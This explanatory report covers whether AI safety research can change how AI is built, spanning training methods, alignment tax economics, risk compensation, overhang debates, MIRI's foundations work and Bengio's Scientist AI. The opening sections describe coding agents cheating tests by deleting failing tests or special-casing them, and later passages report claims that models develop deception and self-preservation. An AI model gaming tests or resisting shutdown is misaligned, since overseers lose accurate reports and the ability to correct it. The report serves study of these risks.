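# Safety-compatible capabilities: whether safety research can change how AI systems are built

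## What it means for safety research to change how AI is built

Safety-compatible capabilities are abilities that an AI system gets from a design safer than the standard one. AI safety research, the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, may give developers a way to build a system that does the same things with less danger, and developers may then build it that way. Some researchers hope for this, while others expect the same research mostly to make AI arrive sooner. The undated essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* observes that people in the field often treat safety research as separate from the work of making AI more capable, or as a drag on it.

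Two ways of training a coding agent show what it can mean to build AI differently. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a request, such as fixing a fault in a shop's payment page, by editing files and running code. In outcome-based training, the developer waits until the agent has finished and then runs automatic tests. Only the final result earns a reward, so if the tests pass, training makes everything the agent did along the way more likely. In process-based training, a reviewer reads each step (the plan, the choice of files, each edit) and approves or rejects it on its merits, without waiting for the tests. Training then makes the approved steps more likely.

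Both methods can produce an agent that repairs payment pages, but outcome-based training can also teach the agent to cheat. An agent can pass the tests without fixing the page, either by deleting the test that fails or by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Outcome-based training rewards these tricks as much as an honest repair. A reviewer who sees the agent delete a line from the test file will presumably reject that step, so the agent gets no reward for it even if the tests would have passed. But reviewers cost money, and they may miss things or reject an unusual step that would have led to a better repair. Only experiments can show whether step review makes the agent safer and how much skill the agent loses as a result.

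### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next word or word fragment in a huge amount of text, and adjusts the numbers after each guess to make the correct continuation more probable. Most of what the model can do with language, facts and programming comes from this stage. But a pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

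Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. It turns a model that only continues text into one that replies to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying answers supplied by the developer. Each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from automatic tests, a reviewer's assessment of individual steps, or people's judgments of whole replies, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers call all training after pretraining "post-training".

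Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This helps with hard problems because each step becomes input for the next. People can also read the chain of thought, though ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it contains the real reasons for the answer.

Choices that affect safety come up at every stage of building an AI system. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* groups its open questions by stage: how to mix human feedback into the pretraining data, how to supervise steps in post-training, and whether a network's architecture (the layout of its computations) can be made easier to interpret without losing quality. Here, the "design" of an AI system means its architecture, its data, what its training rewards, and the form in which the model reasons.

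### Three effects of a safety result on capabilities

Safety research can add a safeguard to an AI system without changing the system's design. For example, a monitor might block every edit a coding agent makes to the test files, but a developer who switches the monitor off has the original agent back.

Safety research may instead make every AI design more useful. For example, a team that wants to catch agents' mistakes might build a better bug-finder, which would help any coding agent write better code, however it was trained.

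Safety research changes how AI is built only when its results make a different design workable. For example, if a team finds a way to review an agent's steps at a tenth of the price, a developer who had ruled out process-based training as too expensive can use it to train an equally skilled programming agent. That agent has no separate safety component to switch off, because whatever safety it has comes from how it learned to program.

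It is not always clear whether safety research has changed how AI is built. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its parameters, but a developer who skips that stage still gets a model with the same skills, so it seems better to count this fine-tuning as a safeguard. One result can also have several effects.

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* makes a similar division among other technologies, sorting those that reduce risk by how they act on a risky one. Some modify the risky technology. Carbon capture, for example, cuts the emissions of a fossil fuel plant, and permissive action links, the locks that the United States began to fit to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make misuse harder. Others defend against the risk without changing the core technology, as seat belts and airbags do in cars. Substitutes provide the same benefit by other means, as clean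 energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. A new way of training a coding agent is closest to a substitute.

One reason to prefer a substitute to a safeguard is that safeguards added late tend to work badly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of the early Internet protocols, whose designers did not have security in mind and whose users still face the consequences. The paper also cites an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. That figure comes from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition, and it is unclear how well it applies to software that companies retrain several times a year. It is less doubtful that adding safety later costs more than building it in from the start, and is sometimes not feasible.

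### What the claim requires

The claim that a piece of safety research changed how developers build AI is true when three conditions hold, and any two can hold without the third.

Design condition: the research leads to a different design, and not merely to an addition to the standard one.

Safety condition: the different design is safer than the standard design at the same level of capability.

Adoption condition: developers use the different design because of the research.

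The most important words in the safety condition are "at the same level of capability", because a more capable model often scores better on safety measures with no help from safety research. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page of an online textbook on AI safety, gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they improve in general but may also get better at deceiving people. A higher safety score therefore shows rather little by itself.

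Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point, B is safer than A and equally capable, and C is both safer and more capable than A. They call the increase in general capability from A to C a "capabilities externality". This report uses "capability externality" for any increase in general capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Work on truthfulness can have one, because a researcher may make a model more truthful either by making it more honest about what it knows or by making it know more, and the second is a gain in capability.

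Model B meets the safety condition. Model C is harder to judge because it should be compared with a standard model that is equally capable, rather than with A, and such a model might be just as safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika show how to make this comparison for anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model met in training. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and by how well they detect anomalies. Among ordinary classifiers, the two rise together. A method that only raises accuracy moves a classifier along this trend, leaving it no safer than its accuracy would predict. Some methods improve detection beyond the trend with little change in accuracy. The same test would suit coding agents, but nobody has an equally clean measure of their safety.

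The adoption condition depends a good deal on the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by choosing the safer of two designs. Suppose an agent trained on test results solves 70 of 100 programming tasks, while a step-reviewed agent solves 66 and costs 20% more to train. The tax is then four tasks plus the extra training cost. If the step-reviewed agent solved 73 tasks, the tax in performance would be negative, but the tax in money would remain, and the developer would have to decide which mattered more. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not use the term, but they describe the same quantity when they urge researchers to lower the "capabilities costs of safety features" so that future decision-makers include more of them.

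The tax can change over time. Sandberg recounts how solar power began as too expensive to compete, and how continued investment then cut the price of a module by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. This precedent is encouraging, but the advantage of solar power is much easier to see than that of a safer AI system. A solar panel supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, and everybody can see that it emits no smoke. Two coding agents with equal test scores may differ in ways that neither the buyer nor the developer can observe.

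Besides a low tax, the adoption condition requires a counterfactual effect, which is the difference the research made compared with what would have happened without it. A company might adopt step-by-step review because its own engineers found that it raised test scores, and would have done so even if no safety researcher had written about it. The design and safety conditions may then both hold while safety research deserves no credit. Research that brought the change forward by two years would have a real effect, but a smaller one than if the change would never have happened without it.

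An organization can also adopt a safety measure in name only. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the permissive action links on its nuclear weapons, that installation lagged for years after they became mandatory, and that the codes may have been all zeros. An AI developer could likewise announce step-by-step review and have the reviewers approve everything.

The conditions conflict in one respect. Developers will most readily adopt a safer design that also performs better, but better performance raises capabilities. The negative alignment tax that helps with adoption is therefore very hard to tell apart from a capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that safety researchers avoid such externalities altogether. To the objection that some long-term safety problems can only be studied in more capable systems, they reply that many neglected problems don't require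 such systems, that general capabilities are in no danger of neglect, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance them. This reply works well for safeguards but is less convincing for substitutes, since few companies will use a substitute that remains much less capable than the standard design.

### Differential technological development

The idea that people should steer the order of inventions they cannot stop is older than the current debate about AI. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argues that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, because many independent powers could develop it and no ban would be fully effective. He argues that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed what he called differential technological development, which means slowing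 dangerous technologies and bringing beneficial ones into use sooner, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines. He counted developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them first.

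Bostrom included superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early in this scheme. He reasoned that its dangers have to be faced eventually and that it could help with the other risks. He also briefly allowed that it might matter whether people reach superintelligence through AI or through uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. He was already distinguishing a capability from the route to it.

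Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The essay *Differential technological development* quotes a passage in which he argues that it matters who develops a technology, when, and in what context, and that funders can affect all three. Later writers, including Sandberg, often start the history with this book, but the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) rightly traces the term to the 2002 paper.

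*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea into the academic literature on innovation policy. According to Sandberg, one of the five co-authors, the principle is to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". The paper names safety, defensive and substitute technologies as the ones to advance, with low-emission energy as its leading example. It emphasises substitution, whereas Bostrom's examples in 2002 were mostly defences.

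The claims became more modest with each version. The October 2022 working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), calls the approach "a responsible innovation principle" in its subtitle, and its abstract says the approach may still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. A later version changes the subtitle's wording to "an innovation governance consideration" and presents the approach as one lens among several. The peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), drops the name "differential technology development". All three abstracts say that the approach needs people who can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival, and that both are possible only sometimes.

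The proviso is hard to meet for AI. Sandberg regards AI alignment, the attempt to build systems whose goals do not conflict with human flourishing, as a very clear case for the approach, since powerful AI without a method of ensuring its safety looks disastrous. Yet he says the approach works best for technologies with direct and predictable effects, and less well for general-purpose technologies, of which AI is surely one. He also reports research showing that technological fixes succeed most often when they improve an existing standard technical core, while entirely new tools may take too long to develop or never spread. On that view, safeguards and small changes to the usual training recipe are more likely to succeed, and a wholly different foundation for AI is the least likely.

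Sandberg sees one advantage in speeding technologies up rather than banning them. A useful project can go ahead with just one funder who believes in it, whereas a ban fails if anyone breaks it. This makes it fairly easy to start research on a safer design. It helps much less with adoption, because the companies that train the models decide whether to use the design.

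## Arguments about cost, competition and timing

Whether developers adopt a safer design depends partly on whether they benefit from it. Economic reasoning can show what kind of research would change their choice, and how successful research might make everyone less safe.

### When a developer would choose a safer design

A developer that uses the standard design has a reason to switch when this inequality holds:

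own gain from safety > alignment tax + cost of switching

A developer's own gain from safety is the money it expects to save or earn because its system is safer, for example by paying for fewer accidents or keeping customers who worry about safety. The alignment tax consists of lost sales and extra training costs. The switching cost is a one-off expense, such as writing new training software and hiring reviewers.

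In an example with invented figures, a company sells a coding agent trained on test results. The agent has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, such as wiping customers' payment records, which would cost the company $200 million. Step-by-step review would lower the chance to 2%, so the company's own expected gain is 3% of $200 million, or $6 million. But the step-reviewed agent solves 66 of 100 tasks instead of 70, which loses $5 million in sales, and it costs $4 million more to train, so the tax is $9 million. Switching costs another $2 million. The company keeps the standard design because the safer one would cost $11 million for an expected gain of $6 million.

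Suppose safety researchers find a cheaper and more accurate way to review steps. The extra training cost falls to $1 million, and the agent solves 69 tasks, so the lost sales fall to $1.25 million. The safer design now costs $4.25 million including the switch, which is less than $6 million, so the company adopts it even though its managers care no more about safety than before and no new law requires it.

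A smaller advance might not have been enough for the company to adopt the design. If the researchers had cut the tax from $9 million to $5 million, the total would still have been $7 million, and the company would not have switched. Such an advance could still be enough for a company with more to lose from accidents, or make the next advance possible.

Companies also leave harm to other people out of this calculation. If the same accident would cost outsiders $1 billion, step review saves them $30 million on average, and the total gain to society is $36 million. The switch would then be worthwhile for society even at the original cost of $11 million. Research that lowers the tax is most useful in cases like this one, where society would gain more than the safer design costs but the company would not. Making the company pay for harm to others would also work, because it would raise the company's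 own gain from safety.

In 2025 Google DeepMind advised researchers to improve the performance of safe designs, which affects the right-hand side of the inequality. The left-hand side also deserves attention, because a company acts on its own estimate of the risk. If the managers in the example think the standard agent has only a 3% chance of an accident, they will estimate their gain at $2 million, and even the cheaper review method will not seem worth its cost. Experiments that measure the danger of the standard design can therefore change a developer's choice without improving the alternative.

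### Why an early choice may last

The cost of switching also makes a company less likely to abandon a safer design once it uses one. Going back to the standard design would mean losing the $6 million gain in the example and spending another $2 million on the change, so the company would do so only if the tax rose above $8 million. A company that starts with the standard design switches only if the tax falls below $4 million. Between these figures, each company keeps its current design, so two otherwise identical companies could use different designs for years because they started differently.

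The effect is stronger when a technology improves with use. Builders learn something from every reactor, engine or training run, which makes the next one cheaper and less risky and so attracts more buyers. Economic theory predicts that one technology will then come to dominate the market, and that it may be an inferior one. Economists call this lock-in, and Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, illustrates it with the history of nuclear energy. Most nuclear power stations use light water reactors, which have ordinary water in the core, although this design had a reputation for being worse than its rivals. Cowan attributes its success largely to early adoption and heavy development. The United States Navy had developed light water reactors for submarines, which gave them a head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors.

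The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International accepts this account. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, but light water reactors prevailed for reasons that had little to do with the technology. Pressurised water reactors, the leading kind of light water reactor, have since strengthened their position. Nobody knows whether a rival design would have been better, because none received as much development.

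In AI, hardware is also a source of lock-in. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker draws examples from the early history of computer science, when unsuitable machines made good ideas look like failures and delayed progress. She expects the problem to get worse as manufacturers build chips for particular kinds of computation, because ideas that don't fit those chips become more expensive to try.

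*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the warning to language models, nearly all of which use an architecture called the transformer. Chip designers now optimise for transformers, so developers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Such an alternative might be better in the long run but still lose because it lacks efficient hardware. The paper also notes that concentrating on what existing machines do well can help. For example, neural networks advanced quickly once researchers began running them on graphics chips.

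If a safer design became the standard early on, lock-in would help keep it there, which is the best argument for working on safer designs before companies want them. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on the kind of design. A new architecture would be hard to replace once manufacturers had built chips for it, but it is hard to introduce now because they have already built chips for the transformer. A change in what training rewards needs no new chips, so companies can adopt it at little cost and drop it just as easily the next time they train a model. Safety researchers probably have the most influence over changes to training rewards, which are also the least likely to last.

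### When added safety leads to added risk

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, as when a driver with better brakes drives faster. This is called risk compensation, and it differs from moral hazard, in which people take risks because somebody else will bear the loss. A developer may compensate for better safety by releasing a system it would otherwise have withheld, or by using a more powerful design.

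Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call one form of the problem a "dangerous valley". A system in the valley is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but too dangerous for the release to benefit society. For illustration, suppose a new agent would earn its developer $10 million and bring no other benefit, and an accident would again cost the company $200 million and outsiders $1 billion. The company will release the agent if the chance of an accident is below 5%, because its expected loss is then less than $10 million. Society gains only if the chance is below about 0.8%, so the valley lies between about 0.8% and 5%.

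If the agent starts with an 8% chance of an accident, the company keeps it in the laboratory and it harms nobody. Safety research that lowers the chance to 3% makes the agent safer on every test, but it also leads the company to release the agent, which raises the expected harm from zero to $36 million. Research that lowered the chance to 0.5% would be worth having.

Guest and colleagues do not conclude that people should stop doing alignment research. They think institutions can manage the problem, for instance through licences that let a regulator block a release and security that stops reckless groups from stealing a model. They also rank the dangerous valley below the risks that alignment work will advance capabilities more than safeguards and that it will give people a false sense of security, though they say this ranking is not rigorous.

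Competition makes risk compensation worse, because a competitor that waits may lose. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, presents a mathematical model of two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each round. It then chooses whether to deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a less capable version that it understands better, or wait. The most capable version is the most likely to win the race and also the most likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

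The winner of the race gets a payoff of 0, and a disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. The loser gets −*e*, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two states. Each state would therefore rather lose than have a disaster, but the more they dislike each other, the more risk they will accept to avoid losing.

In one example, enmity is fairly low (*e* = 0.3), and one state starts at level 2, the other at level 1. If deploying the most capable version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can hold back at first, and they use the less capable version if the state that is behind catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, each state always deploys the most capable version it has. The table shows three cases, and the figures in its last column come from applying the model's rules to the draft's settings.

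| Risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Wait, then use the less capable version if they draw level | About 4% |
| 16% | Deploy the most capable version at once | About 17% |
| 6% | Deploy the most capable version at once | About 6% |

Cutting the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 16% makes a disaster four times as likely, because neither state holds back any longer. Further cuts do reduce the danger, since the states are already deploying everything they have. *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore predicts that risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies. Bitter rivals deploy dangerous versions anyway, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce the danger than to encourage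 riskier deployment. Lower enmity still makes the race safer, or at least no more dangerous.

The result also holds with more than two competitors, and when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. It fits AI companies less closely, because they compete over many products rather than racing to a single finish, and most of their accidents fall far short of a shared catastrophe. For them, the model mainly shows that the effect of a safer design depends on whether a company is holding back its most capable system because of the danger. A safer design lowers the risk if the company would release the system regardless, but if danger is the only reason for the delay, a slightly safer design may end the delay and do harm.

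Stafford and colleagues draw two practical lessons for scientists who work on powerful weapons. Scientists may sometimes do better to withhold safety findings until those findings can reduce the risk substantially. In other cases, they might do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states use it instead. The second suggestion resembles a safety-compatible design, except that the safer version in the model is less capable. An equally capable safer design would give a competitor less reason to gamble on the dangerous one.

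Competition can also penalise developers for behaving well. If a safer design makes products weaker or delays their release, the companies that care most about safety will adopt it and the others won't. Investors and customers will then move to the less careful companies, which can use their better models to speed up their own research. In time the most reckless company may lead the field. This argument assumes that the disadvantage is large enough to matter and that customers won't pay for reliability, and neither assumption always holds. Where both hold, the less careful companies will adopt a safer design only if it has almost no disadvantage or a rule requires every company to use it.

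### Whether a safer design is worth the speed-up

A safer design with a negative tax can spread without rules requiring it, but it also brings more powerful AI sooner. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much time is lost and when people would have used it.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) argued that evaluators should publish more about what language-model agents can do, even if the information helps people build better ones. These agents break a task into steps and use a language model for each one. His argument relies on the idea of an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody has made yet. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents would accumulate, and once investors noticed, companies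 would make them all in a short time. Christiano argued that working on agents earlier would leave fewer of these improvements for later, when AI would be more dangerous.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and that a day at that later stage would be worth about twice as much as a day now. He expected technical work on the risks to grow greatly as systems became dangerous, and researchers could by then study failures in systems much like the ones they feared. Governments also seemed to respond mainly to what AI could already do.

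Let *r* be the number of days returned later for each day lost now, and let *v* be the value of a later day compared with a day now. The estimated net gain per day lost, measured in present days, is *r* × *v* − 1. With *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the gain is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the trade breaks even. Christiano was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9, which give gains from −1 to 0.8 when *v* = 2.

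| Days returned later for each day lost now (*r*) | Net gain if later days are worth twice as much | Value of a later day needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | No value is enough |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | 1.1 |

Christiano wrote in one passage that it was unclear whether the result was positive or negative, and in another he called the trade "probably" positive. He would have hesitated to speed up agents on purpose, and he thought doing so was a poor way to improve safety anyway, because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements.

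The formula leaves out any benefit from the design itself, and Christiano also considers language-model agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. That benefit can be added as *s*, the good that the safer design does for each day of speed-up, measured in present days. The exchange is then worthwhile when *r* × *v* + *s* is greater than 1. If *r* = 0.3 and *v* = 2, the design must do more good than 0.4 days of extra preparation for each day of speed-up. If no time comes back, it must do more good than a full day. A safer design can therefore be worthwhile even if the overhang argument is wrong, which isn't true of ordinary capabilities research. But nobody has measured *s*, and the values of *r* and *v* are guesses.

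Christiano's estimate of *r* also depends on when he made it. In a footnote, he notes that *r* must average zero over all sources of AI progress, because speeding everything up by one day makes AI arrive exactly one day earlier. He expects *r* to be above average in areas with little investment and below average in areas with heavy investment. Agents were a neglected area in 2023. As investment in them grows, his reasoning implies a lower *r*, possibly a negative one. He rejects the opposite view, based on momentum, that faster progress now simply leads to faster progress later. On that view, *r* would have been negative from the start.

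Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule that safety researchers should avoid general capability externalities makes such estimates unnecessary, because a researcher who follows it turns down the trade whatever the value of *r*. This is an advantage when the numbers are so uncertain and the person estimating them wants to do the work. But the rule also excludes safer designs with a negative tax.

Guest and colleagues make a milder proposal, that governments and foundations should prefer alignment work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. Companies already have an incentive to make their systems more useful, so public money spent on that may only replace their own. They also suggest that funders ask outside experts to look for ways a project could backfire, and consider sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risks. Restricted sharing would suit findings about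 dangerous behaviour better than new training methods, since a safer method does no good until developers know about it.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can keep safety and capabilities apart in this way. They argue that advances in alignment almost always shorten the time until powerful AI arrives, because a system that does what people want sells better and its developers can immediately use it to build the next one. The same holds, they say, for other safety research. Tools that reveal what happens inside a model help developers find faults and work faster, and people can consult a truthful model while they build an unsafe one. On this view, the effect of a technical result depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Faster progress may even be safer in some circumstances, for example if a long delay would let a large stock of unused chips build up.

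The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. A rough estimate multiplies three guesses: safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does, and a month's acceleration of capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month's progress in safety does good. On these guesses, the harm from safety research is 1% to 10% of its benefit. Avoiding every topic with a capability externality could easily reduce that benefit by more.

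The second guess is the weakest. If safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as their colleagues do, the harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit. Research on safer designs probably speeds up capabilities more than most safety research does, because it tries to make those designs perform well. Researchers therefore have to show that such a project brings a real gain in safety, because they can't assume its influence is too small to do harm.

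Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objects to this whole style of reasoning. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that people can almost always find a scenario in which the work they already want to do helps. His main example is the overhang. One person justifies speeding up algorithms by saying that chips will limit progress later, while another justifies investing in chips by saying that something else will. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the supposed limit is always something no safety researcher has yet decided to work on.

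Christiano's footnote supports the objection. Four groups might separately speed up agents, language models, investment and chips, each expecting to get back half a day for every day lost. If together they speed up every source of progress equally, the average of zero applies and none of them gets any time back. Each group's estimate might have been reasonable if the others hadn't sped anything up.

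Chip supply has been the most common candidate for a lasting limit, but Ngo doubts that it will hold. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real growth in the American economy in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that money can expand the supply a good deal. Several safety researchers also now take seriously the possibility of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. If they are right, a chip shortage would not slow the later stages, and people who used up the "hardware overhang" gained nothing by it. Ngo does not expect this to happen, but he points out that the same people can't consistently believe in both a software-only singularity and a lasting limit from chips.

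Ngo compares arguments about marginal effects with attempts to time a stock market bubble. An investor may think the whole market is overpriced but plan to buy now and sell before the crash. He then has to predict what other investors making the same calculation will do, and his purchases meanwhile inflate the bubble. Ngo thinks researchers should choose as if deciding for many people in a similar position, because others will copy them or reason similarly. By that standard, speeding up one input to AI is acceptable only if it would be good for everyone with a similar excuse to do the same with theirs.

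The way the field gives out credit makes the problem worse. In a comment on Ngo's post, a member of a Prague research group recalls that in early 2023 the group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their reasoning, but published none of them. The group got almost no credit for this, and for some time it struggled to find money and keep its staff. A researcher who publishes such ideas and calls them safety work can expect more credit and easier funding.

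Ngo's objection gives good reason to distrust people's estimates of the value of their own work, but it does not establish that the work did harm. Ngo himself says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. In another comment on the post, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check, concedes that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". But he thinks progress on alignment was bound to make AI products sell better, because many of their visible faults are alignment faults. Evidence of better sales therefore can't settle whether the work was worth doing without an estimate of how much safety it produced.

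Another comment in the same discussion describes a kind of dishonest accounting in which people take credit for the good effects of their work but assume the bad ones would have happened anyway. A consistent account has to treat both kinds of effect the same way. Christiano, for example, doubts that chain of thought depended on any one discoverer, because several people found it independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early large language model. If a safer design would have appeared anyway, its inventors did little either to speed up AI or to make it safer.

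### Advancing the capabilities that safety research needs

A separate proposal would change the order in which AI systems acquire skills, but not how the systems are designed. The safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI systems to become able to do safety research before they reach more dangerous abilities. The systems would need to be broadly aligned, good at AI research, and good at messy conceptual problems, such as those in philosophy, where answers can't be tested. They think handing over safety research is less dangerous while the systems are still fairly weak, so they would speed up development of the missing skills while trying to do so without speeding up general capabilities. They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

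Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, suggests improving the strategic judgement of AI systems. A system with good judgement might conclude that it is too dangerous for AI to keep improving itself while nobody knows how to align the results. It could then persuade people to pause, or help them do so. Dai adds that the system must already be aligned, because a misaligned one could use better judgement to take control.

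Critics replied in 2026 that the same weaknesses in present AI systems hold back both safety research and capabilities research. These systems weigh evidence badly, reason poorly about vague questions, and are unreliable when there is no known answer to check against. A method that made a model better at philosophy would probably make it better at planning experiments, and even if it didn't, another team could apply the same method to planning. Ngo similarly expects attempts to automate alignment research to speed up AI's improvement of itself far more than their supporters believe.

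The critics' best example is the instruction "let's think step by step", which helped to inspire the training methods behind today's reasoning models, although it had looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers. Training on a narrow task can also improve other skills, since models trained on logic puzzles have improved on unrelated mathematics tests. The critics say they would reconsider if somebody demonstrated a method that improves one skill in a language model and has no wider use.

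They also doubt that a lack of skill is what keeps people from handing safety research to AI. People have to be able to trust a system before they give it that work, and a brilliant but untrustworthy researcher would be worse than none. Ordinary progress may well supply the conceptual skill anyway, but it is much less likely to supply the trustworthiness. Meanwhile, work that needs calendar time would suffer, because campaigners for a pause and engineers developing ways to verify how countries use their chips can't speed up as much as AI does.

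Supporters of the proposal sometimes answer that a small safety team can't noticeably accelerate an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars. This is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that companies have neglected these skills and a small team could improve them quickly. If that claim is true and companies need the skills too, a team that succeeds will speed up the companies.

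## Proposals for a different foundation

Most work on safer AI keeps the usual way of training a neural network and changes part of it. A few researchers want to replace the foundation by finding a new procedure for producing AI systems, training networks to explain the world rather than act in it, or using only provably safe systems. If one of these proposals succeeded, it would be the clearest case of safety research changing how developers build AI. But the arguments for them are mostly theoretical, and developers would need much more than an argument before switching.

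### MIRI's search for new foundations

In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains nearly all modern AI systems. Gradient descent can produce a very capable network, but nobody chooses the computations inside it, and they are hard to understand. In its *2018 Update*, MIRI proposed new foundations for optimization "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go".

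Nate Soares, who led MIRI, compared gradient descent with evolution to explain why a network trained hard towards one target might end up pursuing another. Evolution favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet it produced people who pursue ice cream and video games and use birth control. MIRI's staff doubted that making existing systems more robust would help much, because they thought a far more capable system built on the same principles would still be too opaque to align. They also thought that researchers, themselves included, lacked precise ideas of what "optimization" and "aiming" mean, and compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered Newtonian mechanics.

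MIRI hoped for methods as widely applicable as gradient descent and much easier to align, but it did not try to match modern machine learning on computing efficiency, speed of development or ease of use. Soares wrote that the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He mainly hoped to produce understanding that MIRI could pass on to whoever was about to build very powerful AI. MIRI also kept the technical details private by default, so outsiders could not check the work or build on it.

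In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had done the research badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that they expected powerful AI to arrive before they finished. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the research, and many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting that the research had made less concrete progress than expected and was being scaled back. MIRI later turned towards policy and public outreach. One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change, arguing that capabilities research has to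 slow down if alignment research can't speed up.

This failure is weak evidence about whether a better foundation exists. One small group worked on it for about three years, published no details and could not say what went wrong. MIRI never reached a design that anyone could compare with a standard network, so no one could test whether such a design would be safer at equal capability or whether companies would adopt it. To change how companies build AI, a project like MIRI's would have to produce an optimizer that people can understand, that works on nearly any problem, and that performs well enough for companies to give up a method they already know how to scale.

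### How Scientist AI would work

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018 for work on neural networks, has proposed a less drastic replacement that would keep neural networks but change what they learn to do. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described the change as mostly a matter of the training objective. He calls the design Scientist AI, and his Montréal nonprofit, LawZero, has been developing it since June 2025. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading AI models were developing deception and self-preservation.

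*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces this behaviour to both stages of standard training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate people, who deceive each other and want to stay alive. In reinforcement learning, it learns to bring about whatever earns a reward, and staying switched on and gaining influence make nearly any goal easier to reach. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its data. Its two main parts are a world model, which generates theories that could account for the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

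Suppose an engineer asks whether a script will delete customers' payment records. The world model might produce two theories: the script touches only temporary files (80% likely), or it also runs on the live database (20%). The chance of losing records is 1% under the first theory and 90% under the second. The inference machine weights each theory by its probability, which gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 90%, or about 19%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have answered 1%. Bengio argues in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that people can't accept confidently wrong predictions about catastrophic harm. He therefore wants calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 19% chance happen about 19% of the time.

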